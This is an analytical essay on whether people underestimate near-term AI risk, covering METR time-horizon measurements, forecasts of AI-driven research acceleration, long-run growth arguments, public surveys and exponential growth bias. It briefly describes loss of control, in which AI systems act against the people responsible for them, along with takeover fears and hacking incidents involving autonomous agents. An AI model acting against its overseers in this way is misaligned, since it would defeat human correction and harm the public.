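# Does the Public Underestimate Near-Term AI Risk? Expectations of Gradual Change and the Psychology of Preparing for Rapid Change

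## What it would mean to underestimate AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a computer program. Many people who study it argue that the public underestimates the harm AI could do within the next few years. Their usual explanation is that people expect the world to keep changing about as fast as it has in their recent experience, so they find warnings of rapid change far-fetched and do not prepare for it.

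Even specialists can apparently underestimate how fast AI will advance. In November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the blogger Zvi published *Quickly, There's No Time*. He told readers to prepare for AI to advance "far more rapidly than in previous years" during 2027, and complained that the people now revising their forecasts, most of whom follow AI closely, should have done so months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that even METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate was near 2. Zvi also worried that some specialists were overestimating the speed by treating full superintelligence (AI that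 outperforms people at practically everything) in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

### Four meanings of "underestimate"

Saying that people underestimate a risk assumes that a correct estimate exists and that theirs is lower. For AI, the claim can mean that people expect the technology to advance more slowly than it will, think harm is less likely than it is, give AI too low a priority among other issues, or do too little about the risk.

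In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The vast majority of the about 1,800 survey questions in their AI database concern what people think. Polls are therefore much better evidence of what people believe about AI than of what they do.

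Expectations of speed are the easiest to check, because a forecast that an AI system will do a named thing by a named date can be marked right or wrong on that date. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. The public therefore expects slower progress than experts do, but whether its forecast is too slow depends on when such a system arrives.

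Perceived risk, meaning how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is, can be checked against outcomes in the same way only if the harm is common enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe favours the 1% estimate by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Ten such years favour it by only about 2.6 to 1, so an observer who first thought the two estimates equally likely should still give the 10% estimate more than a one in four chance of being right.

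Many warnings include no probability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls the idea an outlier. A reasonable chance could be 5% or 40%, so if neither has happened by the end of May 2027, nobody will be able to say how far off he was. For now, anyone who says the public underestimates the chance of catastrophe is comparing the public's estimates with someone else's.

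Priority, which pollsters also call salience, is how high a person ranks an issue against other issues. It depends partly on values. Two people may agree on every probability and still rank AI differently because one cares most about this year's rent and the other about the world in 2060, and neither has made a factual mistake. But if someone ranks AI low only because she thinks its effects are decades away, her ranking depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

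Action depends on facts and values together. A precaution is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, r the share of that probability which the precaution removes, L the size of the loss and C the cost. The first two are matters of fact, though hard ones. How large a loss is, and how much sacrifice is acceptable to avoid it, are largely matters of value. A person who has no useful step open to her faces an r near zero, and she makes no mistake by doing nothing, however large p may be. Zvi offers a test that does not need a settled forecast: a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast 2027 would leave, and also bad if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

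People can underestimate the speed of AI progress without being complacent about harm. In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expected slower progress than experts did but was also more pessimistic. 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### Near-term risks

Near-term AI risk is the risk that AI will cause harm within the next few years, up to about 2030. One example is job loss, which Dreksler and colleagues describe as one of the most prominent risks in people's minds, although most people in North America and Europe did not think that AI would replace them personally in the coming years. Another is misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers or working out how to make a weapon.

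Loss of human control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and that those people cannot stop or correct them. Small-scale precursors already exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. People use the phrase "loss of control" loosely, however. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon complained, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, that some use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. A probability of "losing control" is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

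Mother Jones reports that people who fear an AI takeover used to expect the worst outcomes in perhaps a decade, but have recently begun to talk about the next few years. Most of them still think a few years is more likely than a few months, and do not consider these outcomes inevitable.

### Kinds of non-linear change

Linear change adds the same amount in every period. Non-linear change comes in several forms, with very different consequences for anyone trying to prepare. One way to tell these forms apart is by their doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

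| Kind of change | Quantity x at time t | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (for comparison) | x = a + bt | Lengthens as x grows |
| Exponential | x = a · 2^(t/d) | Constant, equal to d |
| Faster than exponential (here hyperbolic) | x = a / (T − t) | Shrinks towards zero as the date T approaches |
| S-curve (logistic) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens; x levels off at the ceiling K |
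| Step | x jumps from one level to another | None, since there is no gradual build-up |

Suppose the longest task an AI system can manage has grown from half an hour to one hour in the past seven months. An observer who expects the same half-hour gain every seven months will predict tasks of about 2.7 hours in two years. If the length instead keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 11 hours. If the doubling time drops to four months, it will reach 64 hours. Switching from linear growth to seven-month doubling raises the forecast about fourfold, and shortening the doubling time to four months raises it about sixfold again. An observer who knows that growth is exponential can therefore still badly underestimate future task lengths by assuming too long a doubling time.

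The forms are also hard to tell apart while growth is under way. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a curve is fitted to that part alone, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and because an exponential matched its results for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That comparison cannot show whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

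AI progress could accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems, because each improvement would then arrive sooner than the last. Researchers call the full version of this loop recursive self-improvement. Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at publicly released models could instead read recent progress as a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out.

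### How fast AI has moved

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

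P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve stands at 0.8. Neither figure is the time the AI spends working, which is usually much less. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean an even chance on every two-hour task: on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

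*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026 the leading models had reached the limit of what the test could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

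Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press accounts of that update, which say that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and they rely mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

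A third figure comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a composite index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

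The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had estimated in March that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. These errors matter less than they seem to for whether people have time to prepare, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

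Other doubts concern the trend itself. In the spring of 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left it unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. METR (2026) had by then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few for measuring the longest time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that range before o3, so some of their early doublings may have required little improvement in ability.

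The horizon's implications for ordinary work are even less certain. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and most jobs are messier. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used companies' records of their own research work to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the gap stayed fixed at 41 times, real work would trail the benchmark by about 19 months at the 3.6-month doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. But the real-work figures are also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents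 succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. After the METR report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, while Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. The LEAP experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The dates differ partly because the forecasts define the milestone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that an affordable system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than automating AI research. It also asked in April and May, before the November reports.

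### The argument in four premises

The claim that people underestimate AI risk because they expect gradual change has four parts:

1. Most people expect gradual change.
2. AI is changing faster than that.
3. The expectation of gradual change lowers the risk that people perceive.
4. Lower perceived risk leads people to prepare less.

The measured pace of AI progress supports the second premise well for software tasks with checkable answers, but less well for the rest of the economy. Even if most people expect gradual change, it follows only that they are wrong about speed. Concluding that they are also complacent requires the third premise, a causal claim about psychology that could be false even if the first two are true. People may expect slow progress and still fear AI because they distrust the companies that build it or expect to lose by it even at a slow pace. Dreksler and colleagues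 judged that the public in the United States and Britain may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, which fits poorly with the idea that expecting slow progress keeps people calm.

The fourth premise also has an alternative. People prepare when they believe that a protective action works and that they can take it, which psychologists call efficacy. Someone who is frightened of AI but can't think of anything useful to do may be as unprepared as someone who has never thought about it, and a better forecast would not help her prepare.

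## Four pictures of the future: steady growth, stasis, decline and transformation

The premise that most people expect gradual change is about their picture of the future, meaning how they generally expect the world to change. People can have such a picture without ever having thought about AI. They may expect steady growth, stasis, decline or transformation.

### Karnofsky's and Dator's schemes

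In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sorted possible futures by how fast the world economy grows. In the familiar one, which he called "business as usual", output rises by a few percent a year and people can keep up with the changes. In stagnation, growth slows until it practically stops. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year or faster. In a collapse, a catastrophe ruins civilisation or kills everyone, and growth never returns to today's level.

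In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Jim Dator (2009) described an older scheme. He had by then used it for three decades, according to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009). Dator, who taught at the University of Hawaii, collected images of the future from company plans, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and concluded that nearly all of them fell into four groups. In continued growth, which is almost every government's official view of the future, the economy keeps expanding. In collapse, society sinks to a lower stage of development or dies out. In discipline, people turn away from growth because they think it harmful or unsustainable, and organise life around survival, fair shares and some set of values, such as a religion or love of the land. In transformation, technologies such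 as AI and genetic engineering change humanity into a "posthuman" form.

| Picture | World economy | Karnofsky's term | Dator's nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Grows by a few percent a year | Business as usual | Continued growth |
| Stasis | Stops growing, or nearly stops | Stagnation | Discipline |
| Decline | Shrinks and does not recover | Collapse | Collapse |
| Transformation | Grows far faster than ever before | Explosion | Transformation |

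The match is poorest for stasis. Stagnation happens to people when they run out of new ideas and resources, whereas a disciplined society chooses its course and might change a great deal in the process. Explosion also differs from transformation, which is a change in what people are. Explosion is a growth rate, and an economy could double every year for a while and still be made up of recognisable human beings. Dator left out the "flat" picture, in which past, present and future are alike, and the fatalist view that the future is in God's hands.

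Dator insisted that his four futures are equally probable in the long run and that none is better or worse than another. He offered no calculation to support equal probability, and the claim fits badly with his remark in Flux Hawaii's *The Man of Futures* that the forces driving continued growth have come to an end. Both claims make more sense as rules for his workshops, which assign people a future and ask how they could live well in it. As a judgement about risk, the second claim is hard to accept, because his collapse future includes human extinction.

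### What people expect by default

After years of running such workshops, Dator thinks that most people, when first asked about the future, assume that whatever is happening now will continue. In good times they expect good times to last and do not want to plan for bad ones. When things are falling apart, many ridicule any hopeful plan. If he is right, the same habit that leads some people to expect growth can lead people living through a bad decade to expect decline. This is his impression as a practitioner, and he gives no counts.

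In Karnofsky's description of a growing economy, daily life in 2019 was much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010 and hugely different from 1980, and anyone who wanted a few extra years to adapt could usually take them. Future comfort is the reassurance people get from expecting this to continue. They believe that the world will stay recognisable and that they will have time to adjust to whatever does change. A warning that AI may upend the economy within three years contradicts both beliefs.

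Steady growth adds up to large changes over a lifetime. The opening post of an online discussion, *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* (2013), described business as usual as a century in which daily life stays more or less the same. One participant replied that if economic growth continued, the world would be more than 30 times as rich by 2100, and that total wealth had already grown about 400-fold since the Roman Empire. He argued that progress would have to collapse for conditions to stay the same. People who expect business as usual may therefore mean either steady growth or stasis, which would look much alike in 2030 but very different in 2100.

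### Why steady growth cannot last for ever

Karnofsky argues that growth of a few percent a year must be temporary, however normal it feels. He assumes 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies, which doubles output about every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

He then estimates how many atoms could support it. Only atoms in the Milky Way count, because nobody could get beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without travelling far faster than light. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, or about 9 × 10^42 kg. A hydrogen atom weighs about 1.67 × 10^−27 kg, so the galaxy holds at most about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. This overstates the number, because it treats every atom as hydrogen, the lightest element. He rounds it up to 10^70, which means each atom would have to support about three economies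 the size of today's.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar calculation earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes him as saying that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10^200 over 10,000 years. At that pace, it would outgrow the same number of atoms in about 3,500 years.

The exact limit hardly matters, because exponential growth soon passes even a much higher one. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This can't go on*, one commenter replaced the number of atoms in the galaxy with the most information that physics allows the galaxy to hold, about 4 × 10^106 bits. That limit is more than 10^36 times the number of atoms, but a single bit growing at 2% a year would reach it in about 12,400 years. Energy may run out much sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match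 the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

#### Growth without more matter

This argument assumes a limit to how much value an atom can support. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), rejected Hanson's version, arguing that economics is about value, not matter. He asked how a scarcity of atoms could stop people from having everything they want if they accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

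In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds to this kind of objection by working out how good life would have to become. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those perfect years to become about 20 billion times better. He thinks a civilisation able to redesign experience so thoroughly would approach the limits quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for millennia.

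*This can go on pt 2* objects that happiness does not rise in proportion to output. American output per head is more than twice that of Greece, but hardly anyone would accept an even chance of death to move from Greece to the United States. Measured output could therefore keep growing without anyone's life becoming billions of times better. Karnofsky had set this possibility aside by counting only growth in whatever is really valuable, so the two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. He agreed in the forum discussion that the comparison with atoms is an "intuition pump" (a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel plausible) and not an airtight argument.

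Growth could also slow without stopping. *This can go on pt 1* proposes a "simmer" in which the economy grows by 0.2% to 0.5% a year for 25,000 years. That would multiply it by between 5 × 10^21 and 10^54, well below the number of atoms in the galaxy. At the lower rate, output would rise by about 16% over a 75-year life, and most people would probably call that stasis.

#### A limit thousands of years away

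Karnofsky's limit, even if correct, is poor evidence about this decade. If growth must break down at some point in the next 8,200 years, and every year is equally likely, the chance that it breaks down in any given decade is 10/8,200, or about 0.12%.

Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* gives two replies. First, far more people may live in the distant future than in the next few generations, so he cares a great deal about anything that could affect them. Second, he thinks taking a very long view makes people less quick to dismiss strange possibilities, some of which may happen. These are decent reasons to think about the long run, but neither raises the 0.12%.

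Karnofsky's case for a growth explosion this century rests on a different observation, that growth has sped up over thousands of years. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to that history, and when extrapolated, it reaches infinite output before 2100. Karnofsky takes this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it reached physical limits. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most about 20. He acknowledges that people dispute whether Roodman's curve has the right shape. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that most economists expect growth rates to keep falling.

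The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that steady growth will last forever, but anyone who expects it to end by 2030 needs evidence about AI itself. Arguments about distant limits may not persuade many people anyway. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* argues that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, and that warnings about AI should focus on the near term.

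### What each picture implies for AI risk

A person's estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe within some period has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI) × P(catastrophe | AI)

P(AI) is the chance that somebody builds such a system in that period, and P(catastrophe | AI) is the chance of a catastrophe if they do. A person's picture of the future most directly affects their estimate of P(AI). Someone who expects steady growth will probably see AI as one more technology that arrives slowly enough for people to fix its faults. But disasters can happen during steady growth. Nuclear weapons appeared in a century whose growth looks smooth on Karnofsky's chart, and a criminal could do harm with a slightly better hacking tool even if the economy kept growing at its usual rate.

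Someone who pictures stasis will usually assign a low P(AI). But a person may think science is stagnating now and still fear the technology that could revive it. In *A medium scenario*, a commenter says most fundamental parts of science are relatively stagnant and longs for that to change. He thinks a drastic increase in available intelligence could end the stagnation, but he also considers such an increase a source of existential risk.

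People who expect decline may have either high or low fear of AI. Karnofsky lists advanced AI among the possible causes of collapse, alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so a person may expect decline partly because of AI. Another may have little fear of AI because she expects war or energy shortages to shut down chip factories and data centres before anyone builds a dangerous system.

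People who expect transformation disagree about whether to welcome it. In his reading list, Dator puts Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation but Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* under collapse, although both are about the power of new technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that this could bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies as well as dramatic improvements in the quality of life.

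A person who expects faster progress may therefore perceive less risk. A pessimist who gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving before society breaks down, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 15%. An enthusiast who puts the two chances at 90% and 5% gets 4.5%. If new evidence raised the pessimist's estimate of AI's chance of arriving to 90%, her overall estimate would triple to 45%. The same evidence would hardly affect the enthusiast, who already expects rapid progress. Correcting people's expectations of speed substantially raises perceived risk only among those who already think advanced AI would be dangerous.

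### How people see humanity's future

Surveys from before the current generation of AI found much pessimism about the long run. The most detailed is Randle and Eckersley's *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). In January and February 2013, they surveyed 2,073 adults through an online panel, with just over 500 each in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They set quotas for age, sex and region so that each sample would resemble its country.

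Respondents rated two possibilities for the next 100 years on an eleven-point scale from "almost no chance" (1 in 100) to "practically certain" (99 in 100). Fifty-four percent gave at least an even chance that "our existing way of life will end", and 24% gave at least an even chance that humans would be wiped out. The average ratings correspond to probabilities of about 47% and 25%. Americans were the most likely to give extinction at least an even chance, at 30%, compared with 19% in Britain. Education made no significant difference.

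These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone expects the future to resemble the present, at least over a century. They are also hard to interpret. An "existing way of life" could end through decline or transformation, and some respondents may have hoped that theirs would. The scale had no option between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so it measured small probabilities poorly. Some people may also have chosen the middle of the scale because they had no idea. Randle and Eckersley interpret the ratings more as an expression of general uncertainty and fear than as a considered assessment of particular threats.

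They also asked about three responses to a threatening future, with a strong and a weak statement for each. Nihilism here means giving up on a shared social or moral order, fundamentalism means retreating into fixed belief, and activism means changing beliefs and ways of living in the hope of something better.

| Response | Strong statement | Agreed | Weak statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
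| Nihilism | The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and our loved ones | 48% | We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 34% |
| Fundamentalism | The world faces a final conflict between good and evil | 36% | We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 35% |
| Activism | We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | Hope lies with a growing movement for a fairer, more sustainable world | 68% |

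Respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked, and many agreed with several. Only 13 people disagreed with all six.

People who saw a higher risk of extinction were more likely to agree with nihilist and fundamentalist statements, but no more likely to agree with activist ones. Among those who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, 60% agreed with the strong nihilist statement, compared with 44% of the others. The figures were 58% and 29% for the strong fundamentalist statement, and 77% and 78% for the strong activist one. These correlations cannot show that fear causes people to withdraw, and agreeing that the world must change does not require a respondent to act.

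The statement about enjoying life now appealed to 35% of those who thought their way of life was safe and 33% of those who thought it at least as likely as not to end. If expecting a comfortable future explained why people do not worry, the statement should have appealed mostly to the first group. Randle and Eckersley suspect that agreement with it reflects more than nihilism, and many anxious people may simply like the advice to enjoy life. Perceived risk and worry were also only weakly related. The correlation between the extinction rating and average concern about global issues was 0.257, so either one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

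Earlier surveys that Randle and Eckersley review also had gloomy results, though their questions offered few middle options. In 2005, 66% of 1,000 Australians chose a description of the 21st century as "a bad time of crisis and trouble", and 23% chose "a new age of peace and prosperity". Neither option described more of the same. In a 2004 web survey, 45% of 600 respondents believed humans would become extinct, but many of them expected this to take at least 500 years. In 2011, 60 people whom the researchers described as "smart and thoughtful" assigned probabilities of 25% to disaster, 35% to "muddling down", 28% to "muddling up" and 12% to an ideal transition.

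AI was not among the 23 global concerns listed in the 2013 questionnaire. The closest item was "technological changes", with the internet and social networking as examples, so the results cannot show whether people who expected decline or transformation also feared AI. The LEAP survey did cover AI. On average, the public expected slower progress and was more pessimistic, but these averages do not establish that the same individuals held both views. Testing that would require comparing the answers person by person. Testing the influence of a whole picture of the future would also require separate questions about decline and transformation, which Randle and Eckersley's phrase about the end of a way of life combines.

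## Why accelerating growth is underestimated

Someone who accepts that AI is improving quickly may still expect too little of it, because most people underestimate compound growth when they estimate it in their heads. Psychologists and economists call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". People treat a quantity that multiplies in every period as if it grew by roughly the same amount each time. If the bias extends to AI, people could look at rapidly growing figures and still forecast gradual change, whatever their general view of the future.

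### A formula for the bias

Suppose a hypothetical AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour that doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, the horizon is 2^6 = 64 hours. Someone who sees it grow by one hour in the first four months, and expects the same increase in each later period, would predict 7 hours.

Stango and Zinman's model, as Schonger and Sele (2021) set it out in *Intuition and exponential growth*, allows for weaker forms of the error. If a quantity grows at rate r for t periods, the person perceives it as multiplying by

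(1 + r)^((1 − θ)t)

where θ is the strength of the bias and an unbiased person has θ = 0. In the example r is 1 and t is 6, so a person with θ = 0.5 expects 2^3 = 8 hours. An unbiased person who thought the doubling time was eight months would make the same forecast.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, object that this type of model makes people wrong even about the first period, before anything has compounded. With θ = 0.5, a person would expect 1.4 hours after four months instead of 2. About three-quarters of the participants in their own experiment worked out a single period of interest correctly. The model also cannot reproduce a complete neglect of compounding, which they observed in about a third of their sample. In their alternative, the person perceives the quantity as multiplying by

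(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt

where α is accuracy. It is as if only a share α of each gain went on to produce further gains while the rest sat idle. A person with α = 1 is correct, one with α = 0 expects the straight-line 7 hours, and one with α = 0.5 expects about 14.

A person's straight-line forecast depends on the period they think in. In the example, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, from 1 hour to 8. Someone who thinks in years sees a gain of 7 hours in the first year, adds 7 more for the second and expects 15 hours after two years. Someone who thinks in months sees a gain of about 19% in the first month, adds that same amount every month and expects only 5.5 hours after two years. Levy and Tasoff point out that shorter periods generally produce larger errors, because people then ignore more of the compounding.

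Revising the forecast as new figures arrive only partly corrects the underestimate. After a year, the horizon has reached 8 hours, having grown by 4 hours in the last four months. Someone who then expects another 4 hours every four months will forecast 20 hours at the end of the second year, still less than a third of the true figure. People who update this way will keep being surprised, which may partly explain the late revisions that Zvi complained about.

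### Experiments with pollution and money

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what Levy and Tasoff believe was the first experiment on the bias. People saw a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and predicted its value five years later. This index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach about 22,000. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people behaved as if they applied a constant growth factor that was much too small, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would predict about 400. Adding the latest yearly gain five times gives about 610, so these people predicted even less growth than a straight line through the last two points would give.

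In the 1978 paper, longer series did not improve people's predictions. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors when the series was inverted so that they saw a falling quantity. About a quarter of those who received numbers then answered correctly. For the hypothetical AI system, a falling quantity might be the number of pieces into which someone must divide a 64-hour project before handing it over: 64 today, 32 in four months and one in two years.

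Writers on COVID-19 made the 1975 experiment famous again, but *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises it as flawed research. One weakness is that participants could not infer from five numbers that growth would continue. Pollution that rose more than 7,000-fold in nine years would either poison everyone or force governments to act, so a participant who predicted a few hundred may have been thinking sensibly about pollution.

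Levy and Tasoff avoided this problem by stating the growth rate and how long it would last. They asked 569 Americans from a nationally representative panel ten questions about the value of investments. One question was about $100 growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, but a person who ignores compounding would say $300. Participants had a week, could use any calculator and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. The median α was still only 0.53. A third of participants had an α of zero, and 4% were fully accurate. If the median participant were equally biased about AI, she would expect the hypothetical system to reach about 16 hours.

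The bias also correlates with people's financial behaviour outside experiments. Stango and Zinman found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. In Levy and Tasoff's data, a fully accurate person had 55% to 90% more savings than a fully biased person of the same income, age and education, though they caution that the correlation does not establish causation.

The bias matters more when growth is faster. At 5% interest for 20 periods, someone who ignores compounding underestimates the final sum by only 25%. In the AI example, the same mistake gives an estimate that is 89% too low. Habits that work tolerably well for a savings account could therefore fail badly for a technology that doubles several times a year.

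### Coronavirus cases and attempts at correction

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 online study in which Americans guessed the country's total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. A person could similarly overrate what AI can do today and still underestimate what it will do in two years.

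Conservatives guessed a flatter curve than liberals did, and Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump playing down the virus. Participants were recalling the recent past, so their answers probably reflected what they had heard about the outbreak as well as any trouble they had with compounding.

Two further studies tried to correct the error. In one, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a steady pace, and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly. In the other, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Some participants first wrote down estimates for four intermediate dates, three days apart. They gave final predictions 173% higher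 than those of people who predicted only the final number, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the step-by-step study in November 2020 with 124 German students, most of whom had recently taken mathematics at school. The students who received help gave estimates 142% higher on average. They were also more willing to accept limits on meeting other people, but the help had no significant effect on approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks or moving some teaching online. A sample this small could easily have missed modest effects.

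They also doubt some of the American data. Many participants entered unrealistically high numbers at the first step, and Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10% to 15% of them did not read the question properly or answered at random. Careless answers push the average up because a guess can be millions too high but only thousands too low.

Many earlier corrections had failed, but Lammers and colleagues think theirs worked partly because people cared so much about the virus. They cite research on Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s as evidence that living through exponential growth makes people more ready to learn about it. Most people have no comparable experience of AI.

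### Doubling times and charts

Schonger and Sele found that people's estimates of growth depend heavily on how the growth is described. In March 2020 they told 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections and asked for an intuitive estimate of the number after 30 days. Half the students received a daily growth rate and the other half received the equivalent doubling time. The last column below converts the median answers into θ in Stango and Zinman's formula.

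| Growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated | θ of the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | 0.37 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | −0.05 |
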